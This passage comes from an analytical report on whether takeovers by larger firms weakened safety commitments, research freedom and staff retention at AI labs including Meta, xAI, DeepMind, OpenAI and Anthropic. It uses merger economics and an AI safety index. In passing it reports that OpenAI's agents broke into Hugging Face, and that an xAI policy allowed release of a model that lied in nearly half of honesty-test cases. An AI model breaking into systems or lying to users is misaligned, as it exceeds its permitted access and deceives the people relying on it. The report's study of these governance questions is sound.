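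Meta changed its policy twice in about six months while keeping the same chief executive and chief AI officer. Wang may have influenced the first change, but neither he nor the Scale deal determined the company's policy.

Open release also has a mixed effect on safety. Outside researchers can study an open model more closely, but its maker cannot recall the weights or stop someone from training the safeguards out of them. Testing before release therefore matters more than for a closed model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model received extra safety training and met the required thresholds. Meta published detailed results with the model but planned to release its full evaluation report later. Google published its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, but it could have withdrawn that closed model if outsiders had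 found a serious fault in the results.

Meta had first published such thresholds in February 2025, in its Frontier AI Framework. It promised to stop developing a model that reached the "critical" level of risk if the company could not reduce the danger. This commitment was stronger than a promise to test, because it covered development as well as release.

However, the thresholds were narrowly defined. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* points out that a model crossed one only if it had all the capabilities needed to carry out a threat. If a biological attack required five difficult steps, a model that could help with four might not cross the threshold, even though a group with one trained specialist could complete the fifth.

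Meta replaced the framework in April 2026, on the day it unveiled Muse Spark. The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control over an AI system to the earlier risks of cyberattacks and of chemical and biological weapons. Meta called the update "more rigorous", and it did cover more risks. By October the company was using a third name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta wrote each version, ran the tests and judged the results.

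LeCun gave a reason for caution about those results when he told Heikkilä that the Llama 4 team had "fudged" its scores "a little bit" by using different versions of the model for different benchmarks. In April 2025, Meta had denied a separate accusation that it trained Llama 4 on test questions. The benchmarks measured performance rather than danger, and the episode came before Wang arrived. Still, Meta was under pressure to look competitive and had given the public a misleading picture of its model.

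Wang also set up a new safety team, known inside Meta as TBA, for "To Be Aligned". In June 2026 Meta hired staff from Virtue AI, a start-up that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, to strengthen its safety work. The hires included the start-up's co-founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. Meta let them all go about four months later. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Gold (2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*) that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned", blamed clashing work styles and said the division was still focused on safety and alignment. There is no public evidence that these specialists had objected to a release, but Meta lost them two weeks before it published the weights of its largest open model.

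### xAI's mergers and the loss of its founders

Musk started xAI in 2023 as what he called a safer alternative to OpenAI. He registered it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Inflection's. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024 without announcing it. xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025 and joined SpaceX almost a year after that, so neither merger can have caused the change.

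xAI's merger with X in March 2025 valued the combined company at $113 billion. SpaceX then paid $250 billion in its own shares for xAI, according to Infobae's *SpaceX despidió a unas 60 personas del equipo que crea videos* (2026), and made it a wholly owned subsidiary. No published account of the sale mentions a promise of independence for the lab.

Two of xAI's founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, resigned within days. Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI's Founding Team* (2026) reports that six founders, half of the original team, had by then left. Most of the six had left before the SpaceX deal, for different reasons. Greg Yang, for example, stepped back in January because of Lyme disease. Wu and Ba were publicly friendly about their departures. Vahid Kazemi, who had worked on audio models, was more critical and said he had regularly worked twelve-hour days, including weekends and holidays.

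Musk said that xAI had reorganised to "improve speed of execution" and had to part with some people. Employees also had money from the merger to leave with, and The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* notes that several were using it to start companies. The terms of DeepMind's sale, by contrast, had apparently encouraged its founders to stay by making them wait for part of their money.

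More than 50 researchers and engineers left xAI between the merger and May, according to reports cited by Infobae. At least 11 of them went to Meta, despite the turmoil there.

SpaceX had begun to rent out its computing power. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* summarises a New York Times report that put Anthropic's payments at about $3.1 billion a month. In August 2026 Musk reportedly renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He asked engineers to justify their use of processors and warned that they could lose their jobs for wasting them.

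Rivals would now pay for idle processors, so an experiment had to be worth more than the price they would pay for the same machines. In November the division's president, Michael Nicolls, disbanded the team of about 60 behind Grok Imagine, which generates images and video. The Information reported that the company was prioritising coding tools and agents. SpaceX had not publicly confirmed the cuts when the first reports appeared.

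### Safety work at xAI

In February 2026 two former xAI employees told The Verge that staff had become disillusioned with the company's disregard for safety. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". According to other accounts from the interviews, Musk wanted Grok to be less restricted because he regarded safety measures as a form of censorship. Both former employees were anonymous. At least one had left before the latest departures, so their statements are better evidence about xAI before the SpaceX purchase than after it.

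Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leading position, has made a similar complaint under his own name. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, he alleges that Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to xAI's leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond. No court has ruled on the allegations.

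Kim and the former employees agree that safety work was weak but disagree about who was responsible. Kim alleges in his complaint that Musk expected proper testing and that Ba, Kim's supervisor, ignored those instructions. Observer says Ba led AI safety at xAI. Kim has a legal reason to claim that his concerns matched what the company's owner wanted, since that makes his dismissal look less justified. But he knew the work much more closely than most outsiders, and a complaint that does not blame Musk is not an obvious way to attract attention.

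The most visible failure came in the weeks before the SpaceX purchase, when users of X had Grok alter photographs of real people to undress or sexualise them. Grok produced more than a million sexualised images, including some of minors, according to Liberal.gr's *Παραιτήσεις στελεχών και επικρίσεις για την ασφάλεια του Grok*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. In January X limited the tool and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that users who created illegal content would face consequences.

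xAI had a published safety policy throughout. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted xAI and Meta among twelve companies with one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies, including Meta, whose policies dealt with how often they would test their models. xAI was not among them.

The version that xAI published in August 2025 dealt mainly with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. One of its numerical limits allowed xAI to release a model that lied in almost half the cases on an honesty test. Sexualised pictures of real people were not among its main subjects, so xAI could have met every limit and still released the image tool. xAI's terms of use did forbid people to make pornographic likenesses of others or to sexualise children, but they placed the duty on users, when the company could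 have prevented much of the harm by changing the tool.

### What each company had promised

| Subject | Promise and form | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FAIR's research results | Spoken promise to LeCun in 2013 that they would be public | Meta reportedly added a review before publication in 2025 |
| FAIR's place in Meta | No known promise | Wang took charge in 2025 |
| Meta's model weights | Public statements in favour of open release, with no binding commitment | Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights for six months |
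| Catastrophic risks at Meta | Published policy to stop development in some cases | Meta has replaced the policy, and no known case tested it |
| xAI's public purpose | Legal duty on its directors | xAI gave up the status by May 2024 |
| Safety of Grok | Musk's public assurances and a published policy | Former staff dispute the assurances, and the policy barely touched the image scandal |
| xAI's independence from SpaceX | No known promise | xAI became a subsidiary, and SpaceX rents processors to its rivals |

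LeCun was in the position closest to Hassabis's, because he had asked for terms before joining Meta, when the company badly wanted him. Although he could not enforce Meta's promise, he was free to leave, and investors were ready to fund his next lab. The researchers who stayed at FAIR had no comparable agreement.

xAI's benefit status had more legal force than anything LeCun obtained, but it depended on people whom Musk could outvote. Such duties usually allow only directors and shareholders to sue, and employees or users of Grok would have had no standing to defend the company's purpose.

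A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and lets the attorney general seek penalties if they do not. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new text and explain the change.

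## Whether acquisition was the cause

Morale fell and safety commitments weakened at several labs after a larger firm took them over, but the same might have happened without a takeover. The best test would compare acquired labs with similar labs that stayed independent. Economists have made such comparisons for thousands of ordinary technology companies, but they measured departures, pay and patents, so their results provide only indirect evidence about morale and almost none about safety.

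### Who leaves after a start-up is sold

Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census Bureau records to follow about 230,000 people who worked at 3,700 young high-tech firms that were acquired between 1990 and 2011. Kim compared them with regular hires who joined the same buyers in the same years, matched by pay, age and sex. Kim excluded founders and the earliest employees, because the study was about people who had no say in the sale. Kim also excluded anyone who worked for the buyer for less than two quarters.

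In the first year after the purchase, 34 per cent of the acquired workers left, compared with 12 per cent of the recruits. The gap then narrowed, and over three years the acquired workers were only about 15 per cent more likely to leave. The often-quoted first-year figure of 33 per cent, which appears in Somers's *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, comes from an earlier draft.

Kim's explanation is that acquired workers, unlike recruits, did not choose their employer. To test this, Kim scored every firm by how many of its former employees had joined start-ups instead of established companies. Acquired workers whose old firm scored higher than the buyer were about 50 per cent more likely to leave in the first year than other acquired workers. The same mismatch made almost no difference to recruits, who had presumably known what they were joining. High earners were especially likely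 to leave after an acquisition, though not until the second year, perhaps because they were waiting for their shares.

*Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022) found a similar gap using more than 30 million CVs and two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies. The gap was widest among senior staff and people with advanced degrees, groups that include most AI researchers.

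Kim could not tell from the records who had resigned and who had lost their job, although acquired workers and other new hires who left were about equally likely to become unemployed. A bigger problem is that both studies compared acquired workers with the buyer's other new hires, not with people at similar start-ups that were not bought. Start-up employees may change jobs often whoever owns the company. The studies are good evidence that a buyer keeps a smaller share of the people it acquires than of the people it hires, but they do not establish that the sale made anyone leave.

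The published version of Kim's *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* adds that the gap was smaller where the founders stayed together and where the buyer kept the start-up structurally separate. DeepMind was a separate lab for nine years after its sale, and two of its three founders stayed throughout. Kim's evidence suggests that DeepMind should have lost fewer people in those years than most acquired companies, and that its losses should have risen once Google merged it with Brain.

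### Research after completed and failed mergers

*Firm Boundaries Matter* (Seru, 2014) uses a better comparison group, the targets of friendly mergers that collapsed for reasons unrelated to the targets' research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. These firms indicate what would have happened to the acquired firms if they had stayed independent.

Seru measured the novelty of a firm's research by how often later patents cited its patents, then compared the change at acquired firms with the change at firms whose mergers had failed. Suppose citations per patent fell from 10 to 3 after completed mergers and from 10 to 9 after failed ones. The merger would then account for a fall of 6, or 60 per cent of the original 10. Seru found an effect of roughly this size, but only where the buyer was expanding into a different line of business.

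The explanation resembles the problem of control rights. The head office of a large company knows less about a new project than its researchers do, but can move their budget to another division at any time. Managers who expect this may avoid the most original projects. Inventors who stayed with diversifying buyers produced work with less than half the impact of their earlier work.

Seru also found that inventors left at about the same rate whether or not the merger went through. This is a reason for caution about Kim's figures, since people may have left because of whatever made the firm a target, or the disruption of a sale, even when no buyer took over. By contrast, Ornaghi and Cassi, in *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation*, found that acquisitions of drug companies were associated with a rise of 12 to 19 percentage points in scientists' chance of moving to another lab, compared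 with scientists at companies that were not bought. But companies that attract a buyer may already differ from those that do not, a problem that Seru's method largely avoids.

It is debatable whether Google's purchase of DeepMind was a diversifying merger. Google already did AI research, but it earned its money from advertising, while DeepMind was teaching programs to play games. Patents are also a poor measure of an AI lab's work. Koh, Wang and You (2020) found the same decline in patents at acquired firms, but also a significant rise in research productivity after mergers, so a fall in the target's patents does not necessarily mean the deal harmed research overall.

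Low turnover after a merger is not always a good sign either. *Monopolizing Minds* (He and Xue, 2025) examines about 3,300 mergers between innovative American firms from 2005 to 2017. It focuses on inventors in specialised fields where a merger removed one of the few employers. At target firms, these inventors filed about 20 per cent fewer patents a year after the merger than colleagues with more alternatives. Five years later they earned 10 per cent less, and they were 5 per cent less likely to leave. Failed mergers did not have a similar effect.

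This is the mechanism in Grossman and Hart's model, in which people who expect a poor share of the gains put in less effort. It probably matters less at AI labs in 2026 than it did in 2014, because several rich companies now compete for the same researchers. It may also help explain why DeepMind lost so few people while Google was rejecting its bids for independence.

### Retention at AI labs

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) estimated from LinkedIn profiles that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. DeepMind, which Google had owned for a decade, kept almost as large a share as Anthropic and a much larger share than OpenAI, both of which were independent. The estimates rely on what people write about themselves, and the one for Meta covers the whole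 company because its AI staff have no separate LinkedIn page.

More recent data are worse for DeepMind. Nolan reports that Zeki Data counted about two arrivals for every departure at DeepMind in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 2025 ratios of 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Zeki compiled public information on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, leaving out managers and executives.

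These ratios of arrivals to departures depend on how fast a lab is growing as well as on how many people leave. If two labs of 1,000 people each lose 100 a year, and one hires 200 while the other hires 2,000, their ratios are 2 and 20, although staff are equally likely to leave either lab. The yearly growth rate *g* equals the share of staff who leave times (*r* − 1), where *r* is the ratio, so that share can be roughly estimated as *g* ÷ (*r* − 1).

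Zeki put average yearly growth in research and engineering staff at 152 per cent for Anthropic and 97 per cent for OpenAI. The formula then gives yearly departures of about 7 per cent of start-of-year staff at Anthropic and 21 per cent at OpenAI. For Google DeepMind, which grew by 27 per cent a year, it gives about 2 per cent using the 2023 ratio of 12, or 27 per cent using the latest ratio. That range is too wide to be of much use, because the growth figures are averages over several years and the ratios are not. The safer finding is that departure rates at Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which has a parent company, differ by a factor of about three.

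DeepMind was still gaining twelve people for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, nine years after its sale, so the purchase itself had not made it unattractive to staff. The decline came after Google merged it with Brain and turned it towards products. But ChatGPT had appeared five months before the merger, and rivals' pay rose over the same years, so the timing does not show how much of the decline was due to integration and how much to competition.

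New independent labs also have trouble keeping people. Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, lost its fourth co-founder within a year when Lilian Weng left in July 2026 (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026). Such labs can offer shares that may become very valuable, but they cannot match the cash that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic pay (Fortune, 2026).

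### OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI spread the work among its other research groups. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that the team had been "struggling for compute". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left, two of them reportedly dismissed over alleged leaks.

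OpenAI gave much the same reasons as Google gives when it moves its responsibility teams. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) notes that Google and Meta had also dispersed such teams, and that all three companies said safety work should happen throughout the organisation. Critics replied that a dedicated team can more easily get resources and a say in decisions.

The Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models, was just as unsettled. OpenAI moved its head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024 without announcing it. His replacement, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring and became an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work and that a Safety Advisory Group was in charge of governance (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). If Google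 had owned OpenAI, observers would probably have blamed Google for these changes.

The dismissals of October 2026 are harder to interpret. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI, and two of them had helped investigate how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI had let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. It then fired all three researchers for what it called a breach of trust, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni wrote that the company complained in the exit call of too much contact with outside safety organisations. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak heard a similar complaint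 about METR and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

Balesni denies sharing any company secrets and calls the stated reason a pretext. OpenAI says the firings were unrelated to safety concerns and that it agrees with the researchers' recommendations on outside testing. It has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the researchers' fear that colleagues will now speak less freely is plausible, as a similar fear was at Google.

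Many people at the leading labs share some of the three researchers' worries. Wang and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to control the pace of AI development. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier labs.

Anthropic is the more surprising case, because former OpenAI employees founded it to be the more careful company. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors were doing. Google had made its own protections conditional on what other developers did a year earlier.

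The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have weakened their pause commitments as well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the industry's voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since said they would support a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

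OpenAI and Anthropic are imperfect examples of independent labs. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, and both labs buy computing power from large technology firms. But neither has a parent company that can dismiss its chief executive or move its safety staff, and both changed their commitments themselves.

### The AI Safety Index

The index, published in July 2026, is the broadest comparison of owned and independent labs. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

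| Company | Ownership | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | Independent | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Bought by Google in 2014 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C− |
| Meta | Labs inside a large firm | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | Independent | 0.88 | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a large firm | 0.87 | F | D− | D− |
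| xAI | Bought by SpaceX in 2026 | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Independent, with a hedge fund behind it | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Independent | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five independent companies average 1.32 and the four that belong to larger firms average 1.21, a gap of about a tenth of a point. If DeepSeek counts as owned because of its hedge fund, the gap grows to almost half a point. Because reclassifying one company changes the result so much, these averages are not a sound basis for any conclusion about ownership.

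Restricting the comparison to similar companies does not solve the problem. Among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, the two acquired labs have the lowest scores, as the ownership explanation predicts. But four labs can form six pairs, so any given pair would score lowest one time in six by chance. The pattern also disappears if Mistral is included, because it is independent and has the lowest score. The labs differ in age, country, wealth and leadership as well, and no statistical method can account for that many differences with so few cases.

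Changes over time are a little more useful. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, xAI has dropped from a D to an F and from fourth place to seventh. SpaceX bought xAI in that period, but the scandal over Grok's sexualised images had begun before the sale, and the new edition added an indicator for serious incidents. OpenAI's grade also fell, while Google DeepMind's stayed the same.

The grades in individual areas are more informative than the totals. Google DeepMind matched both independent leaders on risk assessment, so belonging to Google had not left it behind in testing. It did worse on governance, where the reviewers could not tell which body inside Google could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. They also found a gap between Hassabis's public statements on safety and Google's political conduct, as one would expect when the head of a lab does not control the company's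 lobbying. But OpenAI's executives can likewise overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewers found similar gaps between words and conduct at OpenAI and xAI.

The experts relied mostly on what companies publish and could not verify it. Only five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, and answering it counts towards the grade. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one indicator in its index is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence. The index therefore measures openness and agreement with the institute's aims as well as safety.

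### What the rival explanations predict

Ownership, competition, government pressure, weak results and individual leaders could each have caused falling morale or weaker commitments.

| Explanation | Prediction | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Changes follow a takeover or reorganisation, and independent labs keep similar promises | Google refused DeepMind independence and closed its health review panel before the chatbot race began | Anthropic and OpenAI weakened their pause commitments |
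| Competition | Labs of every kind loosen the promises that slow them down | Four leading developers weakened pause commitments, and both Google and OpenAI released products before the safety reports | No rival forced DeepMind to hand Streams to Google |
| Government pressure | Limits on military use give way when a government demands it | Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms in 2026 | Google deleted its ban on weapons a year before that demand |
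| Weak results | Morale falls and reorganisations follow when a model disappoints | Meta's changes after Llama 4, and low morale over the late Gemini 3.5 Pro | Kirsch and Liguori resigned over contracts, not delays |
| Individual leaders | Problems follow a person from one post to another, or end when that person leaves | Staff complained of bullying by Suleyman, and xAI's safety record reflects Musk's views | Companies with very different leaders weakened the same kind of pledge |

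Competition is the best explanation for the retreat from commitments to pause. Keeping such a commitment puts a company at a disadvantage only if a rival might overtake it, and both independent labs and those owned by larger firms abandoned them. Competition also explains much of the movement of staff in 2026, since the labs that gained the most staff were growing quickly and about to list their shares.

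Ownership better explains broken promises about who controls a lab's technology. DeepMind's founders had wanted to keep their work away from militaries and patients' records away from Google, but Google had the legal power and a commercial reason to decide otherwise. Among independent labs, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's demand and Anthropic refused it. An independent DeepMind might have done either, but as part of Google it could not make the choice itself.

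The causes also affect each other. In the economic model of *Startup Acquisitions* (2023), either of two rivals may buy a start-up mainly to keep its staff from the other, even when the purchase would lose money on its own. Competition causes the acquisition in that model, so any problems that follow result from both. Government pressure may also work through ownership, because a firm with many public contracts has more to lose by refusing a government's demands than a lab with only one.

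Departures from Google DeepMind could help test these explanations. Gemini 4 has put Google back among the leaders, so departures should fall if weak results were the main problem and continue if the main problem was the loss of autonomy. Jasjit Sekhon moved to Anthropic in November, but one departure is too little evidence to decide between the two.

### The case that integration helps safety

Frontier safety research needs access to the most advanced models and enough processors to experiment on them. A lab that must raise money every year has to weigh giving processors to this research against using them for the product that will attract the next investor. Leike's complaint about computing power at OpenAI fits this. Google, by contrast, pays for its research out of profits from search and advertising, and makes its own chips.

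A rich owner may also find it easier to delay releasing a dangerous model. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that leading on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do well without the best model because it also has the chips, the cloud business and the applications. If so, Google could hold a dangerous model back for six months, a delay that an independent lab might not survive.

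Access to products also matters. The index's reviewers credited Google DeepMind with strong watermarking, which marks AI-generated material so that people can identify it. A watermark protects more people when the company that invents it also runs widely used services. Researchers who work beside product teams can put their methods into those services and see how the services fail.

Research on ordinary mergers offers some support for this. Chen, Hsu and Zvilichovsky (2020), in *Inventor Commingling and Innovation in Technology Startup Mergers & Acquisitions*, found that patents and citations rose after mergers where inventors from the two firms worked together more. In the drug industry, Ornaghi and Cassi found that output fell only slightly among scientists who stayed and collaborated with the buyer's staff, but much more among those who did not collaborate.

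ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, summarises a study in which listed companies got better innovation results from buying private firms than from buying other listed companies. This does not show that the private firms would have done worse if they had stayed independent.

However, Kim found that people were more likely to stay when the buyer kept their firm separate, whereas Chen and colleagues found more invention when the buyer mixed the teams. An owner may therefore have to choose between keeping researchers and increasing invention. Google's experience after April 2023 fits both findings, since its models caught up with OpenAI's while its advantage in recruitment shrank.

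The case for integration has one main weakness, which is that it describes only what an owner could do. Google had more money than OpenAI in March 2025 and still released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its safety results. Meta and Alibaba are also rich, and both scored far below Anthropic. Money and processors make careful work possible, but the owner decides whether to use them for it and can change its mind without asking the lab.

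### Biases in the evidence

Much of what outsiders know about morale comes from a few unhappy people who spoke anonymously. Readers cannot check what these people stand to gain or whether several articles quote the same person. Some former employees have also joined a competitor or are raising money for one.

Promises that companies keep get little attention. Google has kept a large lab in London for twelve years, and there is no sign that it ever linked hospital records to users' accounts, but these facts are rarely reported. Suppose large firms made 20 promises to acquired labs and kept half of them. If outsiders heard about eight of the broken promises and two of the kept ones, they would conclude that firms break 80 per cent of their promises, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

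Unpublished contracts and gag clauses can also hide breaches. If secrecy cut the known breaches in the example from eight to two, the known cases would be evenly split and the estimate would be right by accident. No one knows which bias is larger, so the public record could make takeovers look either worse or better than they are.

Comparing owned and independent labs removes some of this bias, because both kinds have employees who leave unhappy and both have secret contracts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, gave up shares in the company to remain free to criticise it, according to Transformer. But some labs disclose more than others. The index found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. xAI did not answer the questionnaire for the latest edition, though it had for every earlier one.

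The labs that sell also differ from those that stay independent. Inflection was struggling to win users before its staff went to Microsoft, and DeepMind could not pay for the computing power it wanted. If they had stayed independent, they might have run out of money, laid off their safety staff or accepted military contracts to survive. Comparing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, which raised many billions of dollars, makes independence look safer than it would have been for most of the labs that gave it up.
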